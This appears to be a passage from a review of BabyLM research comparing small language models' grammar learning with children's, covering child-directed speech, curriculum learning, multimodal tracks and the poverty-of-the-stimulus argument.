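How close the models come to people depends on which human score is used. The 20 people who judged BLiMP saw 335 pairs each. Individually they agreed with its labels nearly 90% of the time, but their pooled judgement was right 96% of the time. Reporting the 2023 results, Warstadt and colleagues thought human-level performance was likely within a few years. Models have not reached it, at least under the limit on repeated reading.

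### Does speech to children teach more?

Adults speak to small children in short, simple sentences, which might make grammar easier to find. In 2021 Philip Huebner and colleagues, who built the model BabyBERTa, reported that models trained on this kind of English speech could beat models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia.

*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in English, French and German, with two training tasks and three sets of sentence pairs, and the results were inconsistent. In one case that Bazin and colleagues tabulate, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61% with either kind of text, and they tied again on a test that uses only words common in speech to children.

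Other comparisons do find differences, in both directions:

- Yang, Bisazza and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on a mixture that was about three-quarters transcribed speech, and on Wikipedia. On a test of rules that linguists consider hard to learn from examples, the mixture scored 65% at 10 million words and 69% at 50 million, against 49% and 57% for Wikipedia.
- *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compared the BabyLM corpus with text from Britannica, at 10 million words each. The BabyLM models scored 7 to 8 points higher on BLiMP and 17 to 22 points lower at tracking objects.

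The first result may arise because many of the test sentences are questions, which are common in conversation but rare in encyclopaedias. If so, the mixture helped because it contained the constructions in the test, and its simplicity mattered little. Speech to children made up 40% of the mixture at 10 million words and only 18% at 50 million, with no notable drop in the scores.

Models trained on child-directed speech also failed to learn the tree rule for questions. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. Bazin and colleagues report that the LSTM preferred the tree rule in 15% of test cases and the transformer in 26%. The transformers that Ahuja's team trained did much better, but they learned from an artificial grammar with many clauses inside subjects, and small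 children do not hear many such sentences.

### Easy sentences first, pictures, and a teacher

Children also get simple language before complex language. Curriculum learning, which orders training text the same way, was the most popular idea in the first BabyLM round, where 13 of the 31 teams tried it. They sorted sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how hard they were for a model to predict, and some gradually enlarged the vocabulary. Most found no consistent improvement. One team won an award for testing many such strategies against careful baselines and showing that none helped consistently.

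Curriculum learning was again the most popular approach in 2025 and again did not produce the best models. According to Bazin and colleagues, using the model's own predictions to order the text has more effect, though it seems less like what a child experiences.

Adding pictures or sound to the training text has worked no better. In 2023 a team that added music saw small gains on some tests, and a team that added images saw marginal ones. No entry with images beat the organisers' reference models in 2024. The only entry with images in 2025 scored 49.0 on language tasks, against 55.8 for the better reference model. The organisers dropped the separate track in 2026.

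This is weak evidence that pictures don't help, because the track put them at a disadvantage. Half of the 100 million words in the organisers' picture corpus were image captions, which replaced conversation and stories, and a caption like "a dog on a beach" teaches little grammar. The organisers also supplied the images as lists of numbers already computed by another network, and they think this may have held entrants back. In a separate paper at the 2025 workshop, a model beat the reference models by controlling, token by token, how much it used the image.

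Another track in 2025 let a larger model act as a teacher. The winning entry wrote endings to stories, and a version of Llama scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. It reached 54.4 on language tasks, barely ahead of a simpler method with a teacher (54.1) and well behind the best text-only model. No idea taken from how children learn has yet improved results as reliably as changing the architecture or the training task.

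### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's case for an inborn preference for the tree rule is one instance of a general argument known as the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues set it out roughly as follows:

1. A child has to find the correct rule among many possible ones.
2. What the child hears is limited, noisy and sometimes ambiguous, so it does not rule out most of the wrong rules.
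3. Children reliably end up with the correct rule all the same.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this.
5. So children must have built-in biases, specific to language, that lead them to the correct rule.

English speakers can turn "When do you want to laugh?" into "When do you wanna laugh?", but they can't contract "want to" in "Who do you want to laugh?", where "who" is the person laughing. Nobody explains this to children, and no sentence they hear shows directly that the second contraction is wrong. Yet by about age four, their judgements match those of adults.

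Questions are a less extreme case. Sentences that directly favour the tree rule make up less than 0.1% of speech to children by one estimate, and 0.22% of the text that Yang, Bisazza and colleagues counted. If sentences average five words, 10 million words would contain fewer than 2,000 examples at the first rate and about 4,400 at the second. Whether that is enough depends on the learner, and experiments with networks can help answer the question.

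Large language models show that a system with no built-in grammar can learn a great deal of it from text. They do not refute the argument, because step 2 is about the amount a child hears, and these models had tens of thousands of times more. Small models are the fairer test, and their results are mixed. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on the hard rules, where guessing would score 50%, so even this little text contains usable evidence. But on questions, models trained on 10 million or 50 million words did barely better than chance.

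Other tests of small models also give mixed results. In *Mind the Gap*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 models trained on BabyLM text only partly learned to connect a question word with its place later in the sentence, and often missed the limits on such connections. Children respect some of those limits at about age three, after hearing perhaps 6 to 21 million words. But in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) report that models of this size learn many constructions, including difficult ones, and that the models which represent them better also score higher on the BabyLM tests.

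The two main studies draw different lessons from much the same numbers. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues take the above-chance scores as evidence that innate grammar is not the only possible route. Bazin and colleagues conclude that current models neither disprove the argument nor prove it. These conclusions are compatible, because a score of 65% shows that step 2 overstates how little the input contains, but not that a general learner can get from that score to what a four-year-old knows.

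The failures don't prove that grammar is innate, since a small GPT-2 differs from a child in many ways besides lacking innate grammar. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues added three biases to their models, two specific to language and one general. All three improved grammar overall, but none consistently helped with the hard rules. Someone who believes in innate grammar could reply that these were the wrong biases, which is possible, but the reply would be more convincing with an example of a bias that works.

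### Do children really get less data?

A common reply to comparisons between children and language models is that children get far more than words. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day for four years is awake for about 63 million seconds. One colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels every second would add up to about 7.6 terabytes, close to the roughly 8 terabytes of Llama 2's training text at four bytes per token. Counted this way, the child's advantage in data efficiency disappears.

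*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) objects that the raw volume of visual input means little because most of it is redundant. Someone looking at a screen in a room sees almost the same picture every second. The essay estimates the useful content of an image at a few hundred or a thousand tokens. At 300 tokens per picture, the child's four years of visual input come to about 19 billion tokens, around 1% of Llama 2's text, and fewer if near-identical pictures are excluded. That is still hundreds of times the number of words the child hears, so the objection weakens the reply but doesn't refute it.

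For grammar in particular, the better evidence comes from blind children. They learn language, as Yang, Bisazza and colleagues point out, so sight can't be necessary for it. (The essay also appeals to blind and deaf people, but to argue that their general reasoning often remains normal, and it describes them as much worse at language tasks.) Blind children still hear tone of voice, touch the things people talk about and get answers when they speak, and none of that is in a BabyLM corpus.

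The models' task is easier in one respect. Saffran's infants had to find the words in speech themselves, but in the transcripts that BabyLM models learn from, a transcriber has already identified the words and separated them with spaces.
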